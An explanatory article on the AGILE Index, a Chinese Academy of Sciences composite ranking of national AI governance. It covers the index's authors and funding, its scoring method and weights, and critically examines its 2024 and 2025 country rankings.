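# The AGILE Index: Zeng Yi's international index of national AI governance

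## What is the AGILE Index, and who produces it?

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, scores countries on how they develop and govern artificial intelligence. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, leads the team that produces it. The team takes many separate measurements, from the number of AI patents a country holds to whether it has a national law on AI, rescales them to a common range and averages them into a single score for each country. The result is a composite index, like the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

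Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) intended the scores in the first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, to depict the state of AI governance in each country, help its government see what stage it has reached and where its problems lie, and suggest improvements. That edition covered 14 countries: the Group of Seven rich democracies, the five BRICS countries of the time (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), expanded the index to 40 countries at very different levels of income and technology.

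The index's stated aim is diagnosis, but it gives each country a single score, so most readers will see a ranking first. A China Daily article on the first edition was headlined *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (Asia News Network, 2024).

### Governance to match development

The team built the index on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues argue that too little governance lets AI develop unchecked and harm society, while too much stifles a country's innovators. The right amount depends on how much AI a country has to govern, because new problems and risks appear as research, infrastructure and industry grow. In the 2025 edition, they put more emphasis on adapting governance over time as AI passes through successive phases of innovation. The index's four pillars (development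 level, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness) are meant to cover both development and governance.

The principle is sensible but hard to measure. To identify a country with too much governance, an index needs a point past which more rules lower the country's score. Zeng and colleagues describe no such point in their account of the instruments pillar, where a high score means a robust and varied set of tools, and more is better. Their labels in the 2025 edition also clearly present only too little governance as a failure. They call countries whose AI development has outpaced their governance tools "Governance Shortfallers", while countries with strong governance tools and weaker AI research are "Governance Overachievers", a name that doesn't suggest too many rules are stifling innovation.

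### Zeng Yi and his institutes

Zeng works at the Academy's Institute of Automation. His fields are brain-inspired AI, AI ethics and AI safety, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, warning that advanced systems might cause human extinction. He also signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to reduce.

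Zeng served on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN set up in October 2023 to analyse how the world might govern AI. Its members served in a personal capacity, according to the Chinese text of the body's final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024). *Yi Zeng*, a biography from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists him as a non-resident senior fellow there and as a member of expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

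Zeng sits on the board of China's National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI, which Singer and colleagues describe as a high-level body that helps shape the country's AI policy. He is also on the board of the AI ethics sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. He therefore helps govern AI in one of the countries he scores.

Four institutes put their names to the 2025 edition, and Zeng founded or directs every one of them:

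- The Center for Long-term AI, of which he is founding director, holds the copyright on the reports.
- The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is part of the Institute of Automation. It and the Center for Long-term AI produced the 2024 edition between them.
- The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment works on keeping very advanced AI systems, up to and including superintelligence, under effective oversight. The Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Liu, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, is the laboratory's deputy director.
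- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, has Zeng as its founding dean. Beijing-AISI gives its business as frontier research on monitoring AI risks, evaluating systems, building safeguards, and ethics and governance.

According to Liu Chao Lab, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, whose collaborators include research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as well as several companies.

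The staff lists show that the work has moved between these bodies. Of the 16 researchers named under Zeng in 2024, seven belonged to the Institute of Automation, six to the Academy's Institute of Philosophy and three to the Center for Long-term AI. The 2025 list has 12 researchers, none of them listed under the Institute of Philosophy, although four of its six from 2024 reappear under other affiliations. Seven of the 12 belong to Beijing-AISI or the Key Laboratory, neither of which took part in the first edition.

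Beijing-AISI is a single organisation that does research and acts as an AI safety institute for one municipality. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies for reducing the risks of AI, and Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China's national counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is easy to confuse with Beijing-AISI. Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA was a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represented China in talks abroad and had no apparent staff or budget of its own.

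The membership differs too. Just before the association's launch, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, listed eight members. They included the Institute of Automation, Tsinghua University and Peking University, but not Beijing-AISI. Zeng is the link between the two bodies, and Singer and colleagues count him among the notable figures who built CnAISDA.

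The Chinese state funds the index. The 2024 edition lists one funder, the National Science and Technology Major Project of China. The 2025 edition lists the same grant number and a second funder, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission. Both funders also paid for a separate report on how ready countries are for AI safety, the *Global Index for AI Safety* by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025).

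### Dates and launches

The project began in 2023. The team released the first edition on 4 February 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv a year later, in February 2025. The *Global Index for AI Safety* is dated 7 February 2025. The team released a preview of the second AGILE edition on 8 July 2025, posted the edition to arXiv two days later, and revised it on 30 July. A search for the index's name found no later edition.

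It is much less clear where the team launched these reports. The front matter of the two AGILE editions gives no venue, and the China Daily article that Asia News Network carried on 19 February 2024 describes the first edition only as "recently published".

There is some evidence that the safety index was launched in Paris, where governments met for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The report came out during the summit's wider programme, which ran from 6 to 11 February according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng was in Paris around then and spoke about AI companies' neglect of safety, according to a television report reproduced on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2025).

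Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* says that Saudi Arabia received recognition at "AI, Science and Society", a conference held alongside the AI Action Summit, for its rank in the index. Leaders MENA's *SDAIA President at UNESCO* says the index was "announced at the AI Action Summit".

A Paris presentation is therefore likely, but the reports of it are second-hand and not very careful. The Leaders MENA item is an account of a speech by the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, whose country had ranked well. Economy Middle East credits Saudi Arabia with 8.3 percent of the world's AI safety research, but in the index that figure is the share of the country's own AI papers that deal with safety. Its 217 safety papers are less than 1 percent of the total for the 40 countries. No known announcement by Zeng's institutes settles the question.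 The official side event in Paris on 11 February, which the Tsinghua centre describes in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2025), is not evidence of the presentation, because CnAISDA hosted it.

There is even less evidence about the launch of the 2025 edition. Its preview came out on the day the AI for Good Global Summit, the UN's main AI gathering, opened in Geneva, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings*. The shared date is the only known connection, and it doesn't show that the edition was launched there. Nothing links this edition to the Paris summit either, which had ended five months earlier.

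### The Global Index for AI Safety

The safety index applies the AGILE framework to a narrower subject. Zeng and colleagues scored 40 countries on six pillars:

- the governance environment, meaning cybersecurity and recorded AI safety incidents
- national institutions for AI safety
- laws and technical or policy frameworks
- research, counted in publications and patents
- participation in international safety efforts
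- "existential safety preemption", or planning against the risk that AI destroys humanity

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Twelve countries scored above 40, and the other 28 ranged from Argentina's 27.9 down to Peru's 15.8. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developed countries are generally better prepared. They also find that 17 of the 40 countries have governance instruments for AI safety, and that most of the laws they counted deal with cybersecurity and information security.

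Under national institutions, Zeng and colleagues list a "China AI Development and Safety Network" for China and date it to September 2024. That month Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations in which, Singer and colleagues report, one slide presented a network of nearly the same name as roughly analogous to a safety institute. Yet DigiChina notes that as late as early November, several Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing observed that China had not announced its equivalent of such an institute. CnAISDA appeared only in February 2025. That was just before the safety index came out, so China might have earned the credit anyway, but the entry shows how close Zeng was to some of what his team was scoring.

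Zeng and colleagues found that government planning against existential risk was absent in all 40 countries. They gave this planning 60 percent of the weight in this pillar. The other 40 percent came from company grades in the 2024 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Those grades covered six companies in three countries. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind (counted as British) a D and OpenAI a D-, while xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI all failed.

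How much the finding supports depends on what counts as a plan, and the only criterion in the appendix is a government's "strategic approach to AI's existential risks". Many of the same governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warns of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, and the team credited them for it under international participation. The team evidently didn't count signing as planning, which seems fair. But because every government scores zero on this pillar, the scores can't show which of them is closer to having a plan, and the company grades give no information about the 37 countries without a graded company.

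## How does the index turn governance into a score?

Zeng's team calculates each country's AGILE score on a scale of 0 to 100 by averaging indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into a total. Some of the choices in this method have large effects on the scores, and a few fit poorly with the index's own principle that governance should match development.

### The pillars and their sources

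In the 2025 edition, Development Level has three dimensions: research, infrastructure and industry. For research, Zeng and colleagues count AI publications and active researchers in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They take patent data from the World Intellectual Property Organization and data on large AI systems from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI models. Infrastructure covers data centers, general digital development and the supercomputers on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines. Industry covers private investment and newly funded companies, with figures from Stanford University's AI Index report.

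Governance Environment has only two dimensions, AI risk exposure and overall governance readiness. The first is the number of AI incidents recorded in four databases, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The second is based on existing indices, such as the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and the Human Development Index.

Governance Instruments has seven dimensions: strategies, governing bodies, principles, impact assessment, standards, legislation and international participation. Team members assessed nearly all of it by reading public documents, up to March 2025, and deciding whether a country had each instrument. For international participation, they checked nine agreements and meetings, such as the Bletchley Declaration, and membership of the international standards committee on AI.

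The fourth pillar, Governance Effectiveness, has five dimensions and the most varied sources. The index measures public understanding using school mathematics scores, online course enrolments, Google searches and other data. It measures public acceptance mainly through an Ipsos opinion survey. The other three dimensions are inclusion, which includes the share of women among AI researchers; openness, which covers models and datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face and contributions to AI projects on GitHub; and the number of papers on AI governance.

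Zeng and colleagues match every dimension to articles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which nearly all the countries they assess have signed. Some matches are close, such as the dimension that records whether governments have introduced the impact assessments that Article 50 recommends. But the team also cites Article 50 for the incident count, which the article doesn't call for, and ties private investment and start-ups to Article 117, which is about governments, schools and companies working together to close skills gaps. The Recommendation gives the index a list of topics but doesn't justify the particular measurements.

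### Changes between the editions

The 2024 edition had 18 dimensions and 39 indicators, and the 2025 edition has 17 dimensions and 43 indicators. The team merged the dimension on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals into the one on governance research. It added nine indicators, five of them on public attitudes and inclusion, and dropped several old ones, including government spending on AI and consumer protection law.

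The change of sources probably matters more. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues used data from the Global AI Index of Tortoise Media, a British news company, for 14 of the 39 indicators, including patents, start-ups and public trust. They don't list Tortoise as a source for any of the 2025 indicators. They also used desk research in place of the surveys "with Local Expert Data Assistance" that had produced most of the 2024 scores for laws and institutions.

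A country's score can change between editions because the team measured something differently. To measure governance research in 2024, for example, the team searched titles and abstracts for words like "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then used language models to remove irrelevant papers. It found that 3 to 4 percent of AI papers dealt with governance. In 2025 it searched only titles, for a list of words that included "transparency" and "privacy", and found about 14 percent. The new method gives 10.4 percent even for 2020, so most of the increase comes from the change in definition.

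### Scoring laws and strategies

For most governance instruments, a country gets 100 if it has the instrument and 0 if it doesn't. A national AI strategy earns 100, and the country gets a separate score of 100 each if the strategy includes a concrete plan for carrying it out, a commitment to training, and a treatment of ethics.

In the 2025 edition, a country scores 100 if it has a general AI law in force and 50 if it has published a draft or passed a law that hasn't yet taken effect. South Korea scored 50 because its law had passed but wasn't yet in effect, while Indonesia scored 0 because it had plans but no public draft. Separate indicators, scored either 0 or 100, cover laws on a single field, such as self-driving cars, and data protection laws that cover AI.

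The index now counts the European Union's AI Act as a national law for every country that applies it. In 2024 the team excluded regional laws, so European countries benefit from a change in the index's rules as well as a change in the law. The 2024 rules were also loose about what counts as an AI law. That year's list of five national AI laws includes India's Information Technology Act of 2000 and a Canadian bill that was still a draft. Under the 2025 rules, general information technology laws normally don't count.

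Even the newer rules leave some doubt about individual scores. In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues say the United States scores 100 for a general AI law, but in the main text they say the repeal of its 2023 executive order on AI lowered its score.

This kind of scoring is easy to check, but a strict, well-funded law and a weak one get the same 100. In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues answer that the quality of implementation will show up in the effectiveness pillar, but as we'll see, that pillar measures other things.

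### Scoring counts

Patents, papers and supercomputers need a different treatment, because there is no natural maximum. The team compares each country with the others, using this formula:

score = 25 × (country's figure − mean) / spread + 50

A country at the average gets 50. Each unit of spread above or below the average adds or subtracts 25 points, and the team caps scores at 0 and 100.

The 2024 edition works through an example, the number of important machine-learning systems developed in each of the 14 countries. The mean is 32.1 and the standard deviation, a usual measure of spread, is 67.0. China has 44 systems, so its score is 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50, or 54. The United States has 255, which gives 133, cut to 100. (Zeng and colleagues call the spread "variance", which is the square of the standard deviation. Their figures only work with the standard deviation. With the variance,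 the United States would score 51 and Japan 50.)

The trouble is that the United States stretches the scale so far that everyone else bunches up. Japan, with two systems, scores 39, only 15 points behind China. The team therefore adds a step called percentile-fit normalization, which spreads the lower scores out:

| Country | Systems | Score from the formula | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
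| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 15 |

Zeng and colleagues describe this step only briefly, but recalculating their example shows how it works. The first round applies the formula to every country, and any country above 75 keeps its score. In this example, only the United States does. The second round applies the formula to the remaining countries, using their own mean and spread and a scale that runs to 75. Those above 50 keep their scores, which are the UK, Canada and China. The third round uses a scale that runs to 50, and the fourth uses one that runs to 25. This procedure reproduces the team's figures to within a point, except for the three countries with no systems, which score 7 in the fourth round but have a final score of 0.

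The team has a sound reason for the extra step. The United States has about six times as many systems as China, so a scale set by the American figure hides the gap between China and Japan, even though China has 22 times as many systems as Japan.

However, in either version, a country's score still depends on which other countries are in the group. Without the United States in the example, China's final score rises from 65 to 86, with the same 44 systems. The index grew from 14 countries to 40 in the 2025 edition, so scores for patents or publications are not directly comparable between the two editions. A country's score could change a good deal even if its patents and publications stayed the same.

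### Averaging and the weights it produces

For many counts, the team scores both the total and the figure per person or relative to GDP, then averages the two scores to be fair to countries of different sizes. A country that scores 5 for its total and 3 per person gets 4. The standard guide to this kind of work, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, goes further and says that an objective comparison of small and large countries requires scaling by size. Averaging leaves large countries with about half of their advantage. The team may want this, since the total amount of AI in a country affects how much there is to govern, but the method favours the United States and China.

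After averaging indicators into dimensions, the team readjusts most dimensions to a mean of 50, leaving out those based on surveys and policy instruments. The published results don't quite fit this description. In the 2025 edition, Development Level averages 48 among high-income countries and 24 among the rest, so its overall mean must be below 50. Capping scores at 100 lowers the mean a little, but probably not by this much.

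The four pillars count equally in the total, and so do the dimensions within a pillar. Zeng and colleagues publish no table of weights, but the weights follow from the averaging:

| Pillar | Dimensions | Indicators | Weight of each dimension in the total (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development Level | 3 | 9 | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Governance Environment | 2 | 4 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| Governance Instruments | 7 | 13 | 1/28 (3.6%) |
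| Governance Effectiveness | 5 | 17 | 1/20 (5.0%) |

The incident exposure dimension has a single indicator, the number of recorded incidents. It makes up an eighth of the total score, so the best and worst possible incident scores differ by 12.5 points in the total. That is 3.5 times the weight of all AI legislation, which makes up 1/28. A country that goes from no general AI law to one in force gains 1.2 points in the total.

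These weights arise because one pillar has two dimensions and another has seven, and it is hard to believe that anyone would choose them deliberately for an index of governance. The OECD handbook treats equal weighting as a value judgement like any other, and one that can hide the lack of an empirical basis. Zeng and colleagues don't give a reason for using it.

A pillar's influence on the ranking depends not only on its weight but also on how much countries' scores on it vary. In 2025, scores ranged from 9.2 to 94.2 on Development Level and from 10.7 to 99.9 on Governance Instruments, but were much closer together on the other two pillars. So the ranking depends mostly on how much AI a country has and how many instruments its government has adopted.

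### Filling in missing figures

Expanding the index to 40 countries made missing data a bigger problem. For instance, the indicator on trust in AI relies solely on the Ipsos survey, which covers 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 have no data for it.

When a country's figure is missing, the team multiplies the previous year's figure by the average growth rate across all countries. If there is no figure from the previous year, it uses the average of the country's available indicators in the same dimension or, if the whole dimension is missing, the pillar score.

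This second method adds no information, because it gives the same result as ignoring the missing indicator and giving its weight to the others. Suppose a country has scores of 60 and 40 on two indicators and nothing on the third. The average of the two is 50, so the team enters 50 for the third, and the average is still 50. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) make this point about composite indices in general and argue that it is better to estimate the missing figure from similar countries.

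In the 2024 edition, when a score was missing, the team provisionally entered 50, worked out roughly where the country would rank on the dimension, and then used the average score of countries with a similar rank. Zeng and colleagues wrote that experiments had shown this to prevent large distortions, but they did not publish the experiments. The new procedure in the 2025 edition seems worse for a country with no earlier data, although the edition presents it as a refinement.

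### Does the total measure whether governance matches development?

The index's total score combines AI development with governance, so it doesn't measure governance alone. Two countries with the same scores on the environment and effectiveness pillars would get the same total if one scored 90 on development and 10 on instruments and the other scored 50 on both. Yet the first would have far more AI than it has tools to govern, while the second would be exactly in balance. If the first country then developed more AI and passed no laws, its total would go up.

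In a simple average, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another, which the OECD handbook calls compensability. The handbook advises against simple averages where one goal shouldn't be traded for another. Development and governance are such a case by the AGILE Index's own principle, since more development creates a need for more governance.

Zeng and colleagues include development because they see it as an indispensable foundation for governance. In the 2024 edition, they support this with the strong correlation between a country's score and its GDP per person. But a quarter of the score is AI development, which depends on money, and the 2025 edition adds the Human Development Index, which includes income. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how the index is built. The OECD handbook recommends removing GDP measures from an index before testing it against GDP.

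The pillar scores are more useful here than the total. Subtracting one pillar's score from another's gives at least a rough idea of the gap between them, and the team uses such differences in sorting countries into four types.

### What counts as effectiveness

A country scores well on the Governance Effectiveness pillar if its people trust AI and expect good things from it, if its developers share models and code, if women and older people take part, and if its researchers publish on governance. Despite its name, the pillar contains no evidence that governance works, such as harms prevented or rules enforced.

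The 2024 edition justifies scoring public trust in AI on the grounds that trust helps lay the groundwork for AI's healthy development. This is plausible, but people may trust AI because their government regulates it well or because they have heard little about its failures, and the survey can't tell these apart. One question asks whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, and a "yes" raises the country's score whether or not the companies deserve that trust.

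Including governance papers in the score mixes inputs with outputs, because research on governance is an input. The OECD handbook warns against this and gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending with new products. The paper count also overlaps with the first pillar. The team counts governance papers in the same DBLP database as AI papers, so a country with a large AI research community gets points twice.

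Some of the data are also uncertain. The team uses a software package to infer researchers' gender from their names. For the 2024 edition, the package could not classify about 41 percent of Chinese authors, yet China had the most balanced gender ratio of the 14 countries. To compensate, the team counted 22.9 percent of unidentified authors as women.

### Incidents and the press

For incident exposure, the team enters 100 minus the dimension score, so more incidents mean fewer points. Zeng and colleagues argue that more incidents make governance more urgent, not that a country with many incidents governs badly. A high score on this pillar therefore means a lighter burden. That burden is reasonable to record but odd to subtract from a governance score, and incident exposure has the largest weight of any indicator.

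Worse, the databases count reports of incidents rather than the incidents themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, used three of the four databases behind the AGILE Index and found that they rely predominantly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that one of the three, the AI Incident Database, isn't a representative sample of AI harms worldwide. Journalists pick what is surprising or controversial, and only a very small fraction of what they publish reaches the database.

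*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes incident reporting as a funnel. Somebody has to detect a harm, recognise AI as the cause and report it, and a database has to include the report. Biases at each stage multiply. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easily recorded, while a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

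The country figures fit this pattern. In AIAAIC, another of the databases, the United States accounts for 46.9 percent of incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5 percent and China for 5.9 percent, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues put the American share at 67 percent of incidents involving the 14 countries, with China second at 9.3 percent. They called for further study of the gap and pointed to America's leading role in AI development, which must explain part of it, though nobody knows how much. The team also divides incident counts by GDP, which corrects for the size of an economy but not for the language or freedom of its press, so a government would improve its score by keeping AI failures out of the news.

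### No published test of the ranking

Because every index involves choices that could reasonably have been made differently, the OECD handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the scores with other weights, rescaling methods and treatments of missing data, and publishing the range of ranks each country could have had. Neither AGILE edition includes one. The 2024 edition compares its rescaling method with two alternatives, but only for the machine-learning example, and it doesn't show the effect on the ranking. Both editions refer readers to the project's website for supporting data. To run the test independently, a researcher would need the full set of raw figures, including which of them the team had filled in.

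The index on responsible AI by Adeleke and colleagues had an independent check of this kind, which shows how much such a test can reveal. Norway stayed first throughout the range they published, but China, ranked 42nd, could have come anywhere from 40th to 72nd.

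## Which countries rank where, and what did the two editions find?

The United States ranked first in the 2024 edition, nearly four points ahead of China. In the 2025 edition, China ranked first and the United States second. Zeng's team attributes the swap mainly to a change in American policy, but the index's arithmetic doesn't support that explanation.

### The 2024 ranking

| Rank | Country | Score | Tier |
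|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 72.3 | First |
| 2 | China | 68.5 | First |
| 3 | Singapore | 66.4 | First |
| 4 | Canada | 64.9 | First |
| 5 | Germany | 62.6 | First |
| 6 | United Kingdom | 61.4 | First |
| 7 | Japan | 56.5 | Second |
| 8 | France | 55.3 | Second |
| 9= | Italy | 49.4 | Third |
| 9= | United Arab Emirates | 49.4 | Third |
| 11 | India | 48.1 | Third |
| 12 | Russia | 42.7 | Third |
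| 13 | Brazil | 37.9 | Fourth |
| 14 | South Africa | 34.4 | Fourth |

Zeng and colleagues describe the 14 as representative countries. They included every G7 and BRICS country, then added Singapore and the UAE to represent their regions. The tiers have cut-offs at 60, 50 and 40 points, and Italy and the UAE missed the second tier by 0.6 points. Many other countries next to each other in the table are just as close. The order within a tier doesn't mean much, since Singapore leads Canada by 1.5 points, not much more than the 1.2 points a country gets for having a general AI law under the 2025 rules.

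Richer countries generally scored higher. China and India scored higher than expected for their GDP per person, and the UAE scored lower. China, the United States and the United Kingdom had high total scores but low scores for governance environment, the pillar that counts recorded AI incidents against a country. Singapore, Canada, Germany, Japan and France had more even scores across the pillars.

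### The 40 countries of the 2025 edition

The second edition covers:

- **Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Middle East:** China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
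- **The Americas:** Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States
- **Oceania:** Australia and New Zealand
- **Africa:** South Africa

Of these, Colombia, Hungary, Poland, Portugal, Saudi Arabia and Spain are very probable rather than certain. The edition's text doesn't mention them, but they are the other six of the 40 countries in the team's *Global Index for AI Safety*, published five months earlier. South Africa is still the only African country, and the index includes no low-income countries.

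The 2025 edition sorts countries into three tiers by score. The first tier, above 60, includes China, the United States and Germany. The second, between 50 and 60, includes the Netherlands, the UAE and Sweden, and the third contains every country below 50. The edition shows individual totals only in its charts.

The team also sorted the countries into four types by their pillar scores:

| Type | Examples | Pattern of scores |
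|---|---|---|
| All-round Leaders | United States, Singapore, China, United Kingdom | High and even on all four pillars |
| Governance Overachievers | France, South Korea, Canada | Strong environment and instruments, weaker AI research and effectiveness |
| Governance Shortfallers | Ireland, Israel, New Zealand | AI development ahead of governance tools |
| Foundation Seekers | India, South Africa | Lower on all four pillars, especially development and instruments |

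These types come closer than the total score to testing whether a country's governance matches its development, but the team gives no cut-offs between them.

Some countries' results changed between the editions in ways that are hard to believe. In the 2024 edition, China, the United States and the United Kingdom stood out for their poor governance environment. In the 2025 edition, they scored "highly and evenly" on every pillar, even though recorded AI incidents doubled in 2024 and the United States still accounted for more than a quarter of them. India had the second-highest effectiveness score of the 14 countries in the first edition, but scored relatively low on every pillar in the second. The most likely cause is that the team changed several indicators and compared each country with 39 others instead of 13.

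The team counts Ireland among the countries short of governance tools, even though it applies the EU's AI Act and so gets full marks for a general AI law under the 2025 rules. Its shortfall must lie in other instruments. One possible reason is that several indicators measure whether a country has national principles or standards, and a small EU member may rely on European ones instead. The 2024 edition noted that France and Italy had no national AI principles but could follow the EU's ethics guidelines.

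### Rich and middle-income countries

Both editions compare average scores by income group. The 2024 edition compares the nine high-income countries with the five BRICS countries, and the 2025 edition uses the World Bank's income classes.

| Pillar | High-income, 2024 | BRICS, 2024 | High-income, 2025 | Middle-income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development Level | 58 | 30 | 48 | 24 |
| Governance Environment | 65 | 55 | 71 | 72 |
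| Governance Instruments | 72 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Governance Effectiveness | 44 | 51 | 43 | 46 |
| Average of the four (own calculation) | 60 | 47 | 55 | 45 |

High-income countries are far ahead on development and instruments in both editions. These are also the pillars on which individual countries differ most.

More surprisingly, poorer countries do better on effectiveness. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues presented this as a strength of the BRICS countries, but only China and India scored high, at 82 and 66. The BRICS average was 51, so Brazil, Russia and South Africa must have averaged about 36, well below the high-income countries' 44.

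China's score of 82 on that pillar also raised its overall rank substantially. If it had scored 44, the average for high-income countries, its total would have been 59 instead of 68.5, and it would have ranked sixth.

In 2025, middle-income countries outscored high-income countries by three points on effectiveness and one on environment. Zeng and colleagues attribute the environment lead to lower exposure to AI risk. The other half of the environment pillar is general quality of government, where high-income countries mostly score better, so the middle-income lead can only have come from fewer recorded incidents. Some of that advantage probably reflects unrecorded harms, since the incident databases rely heavily on English-language news.

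The two editions group countries differently. The 2024 edition put Russia in the BRICS group, but the 2025 edition uses the World Bank classification, which puts it among the high-income countries.

### Why did China overtake the United States?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and the 2024 edition counted it as a national AI law. President Trump repealed it in January 2025. Zeng and colleagues say the repeal and a generally more lenient approach to AI legislation lowered the US score, while China moved up with "more consistent and stable AI governance policies".

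The index gives legislation too little weight. Legislation makes up 1/28 of the total score, so a country that lost all its points for AI laws would drop by at most 3.6 points. The United States led by 3.8 points, so it would still have ranked first with no points for legislation.

The repeal most directly affects one of the three legislation indicators, the one for a general AI law, which is worth 1.2 points. The team says the United States was drafting new legislation, and a draft earns half marks, so the loss would be 0.6 points, about a sixth of the American lead. Even that loss is uncertain, because the scoring appendix still uses the United States as an example of a country with full marks.

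This indicator doesn't favour China either. Zeng and colleagues list China among the countries still drafting a general AI law, so it should also have scored 50. The United States therefore scored at least as high as China, and possibly 50 points higher, on the indicator that is supposed to explain the swap.

The United States may have lost points elsewhere because of the repeal, for example on impact assessment or standards. To lose 3.8 points through governance instruments alone, it would have had to lose the equivalent of more than one whole dimension out of seven, which is possible, though the edition doesn't report it. China's stability can't have raised its score, because under yes-or-no scoring a country that keeps its laws keeps its points but gains none for consistency.

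Changes in the data are at least as good an explanation. China led on none of the eight main figures for AI development in 2024, but it led on patents in 2025. Between the two editions, the team replaced Tortoise Media's patent figures with those of the World Intellectual Property Organization and added a dataset on generative AI patents, where China holds 65 percent of granted patents and the United States about 12 percent. The patent indicator makes up about 2.1 percent of the total score, more than the indicator for a general AI law.

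Open models may also have helped China. In the 2024 edition, China and the United States had each released just over 300 of the 1,000 most influential models on Hugging Face. The 2025 edition lists 2,014 influential models from China and 995 from the United States. The change could well be real, but it is unrelated to an executive order.

The swap can't be read as a measure of how American or Chinese policy changed. Zeng and colleagues say they improved year-on-year comparisons for indicators with consistent definitions, but they compare the 14 countries' ranks using the total score, which also includes indicators with inconsistent definitions. To find out how much of the swap was real, they would have to score the same 14 countries for both years with the same indicators, sources and rescaling.

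### AI development and recorded incidents

The individual findings are often more informative than the ranking. In the 2025 edition, the United States and China together account for about 60 percent of the 40 countries' AI publications, active researchers and large AI systems. The United States dominates supercomputing, data centers, private investment and newly funded companies.

The countries behind them have strengths in particular areas. Japan has 8.1 percent of the supercomputing power, Germany has 5.7 percent of the publications, and the United Kingdom has 6.7 percent of the newly funded companies.

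Generative AI patents grew from 1,169 in 2010 to 36,389 in 2023, growing fastest after 2018. China's share is more than five times that of the United States, but the United States attracts far more private investment, so patent counts are evidently a poor measure of commercial strength.

Recorded AI incidents rose by 104 percent, or about 4,000, in 2024, according to figures the team took from the OECD's monitor. The American count grew by 80 percent, so the American share fell from 31 to 27 percent. Security, human rights and privacy problems made up about half of the total.

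The 2024 edition had reported an even steeper rise, with 12.8 times as many incidents in 2023 as in 2022. That rise probably reflects, at least partly, greater press attention to AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, rather than a matching increase in harm. The monitor's figures also change between editions. The first edition gives 4,409 incidents for 2023, while the growth reported in the second implies fewer than 4,000.

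### Strategies, laws and international agreements

All 40 countries now have a national AI strategy, including South Africa, which had none in the first edition. The strategies of France, Italy, Malaysia and Turkey cover two to five years, while Indonesia's covers 25. But every country scores 100 for having a strategy, so that indicator no longer distinguishes between them.

Zeng and colleagues also found that 26 of the 40 countries had passed a comprehensive AI law or were preparing one. This reflects a broad movement towards legislation only to some extent, because more than half of the 26 are EU members and Norway, which the team credits with the same law, the EU's AI Act. South Korea had passed its own law, and most of the others, including China, Japan, Peru and Turkey, were still drafting theirs.

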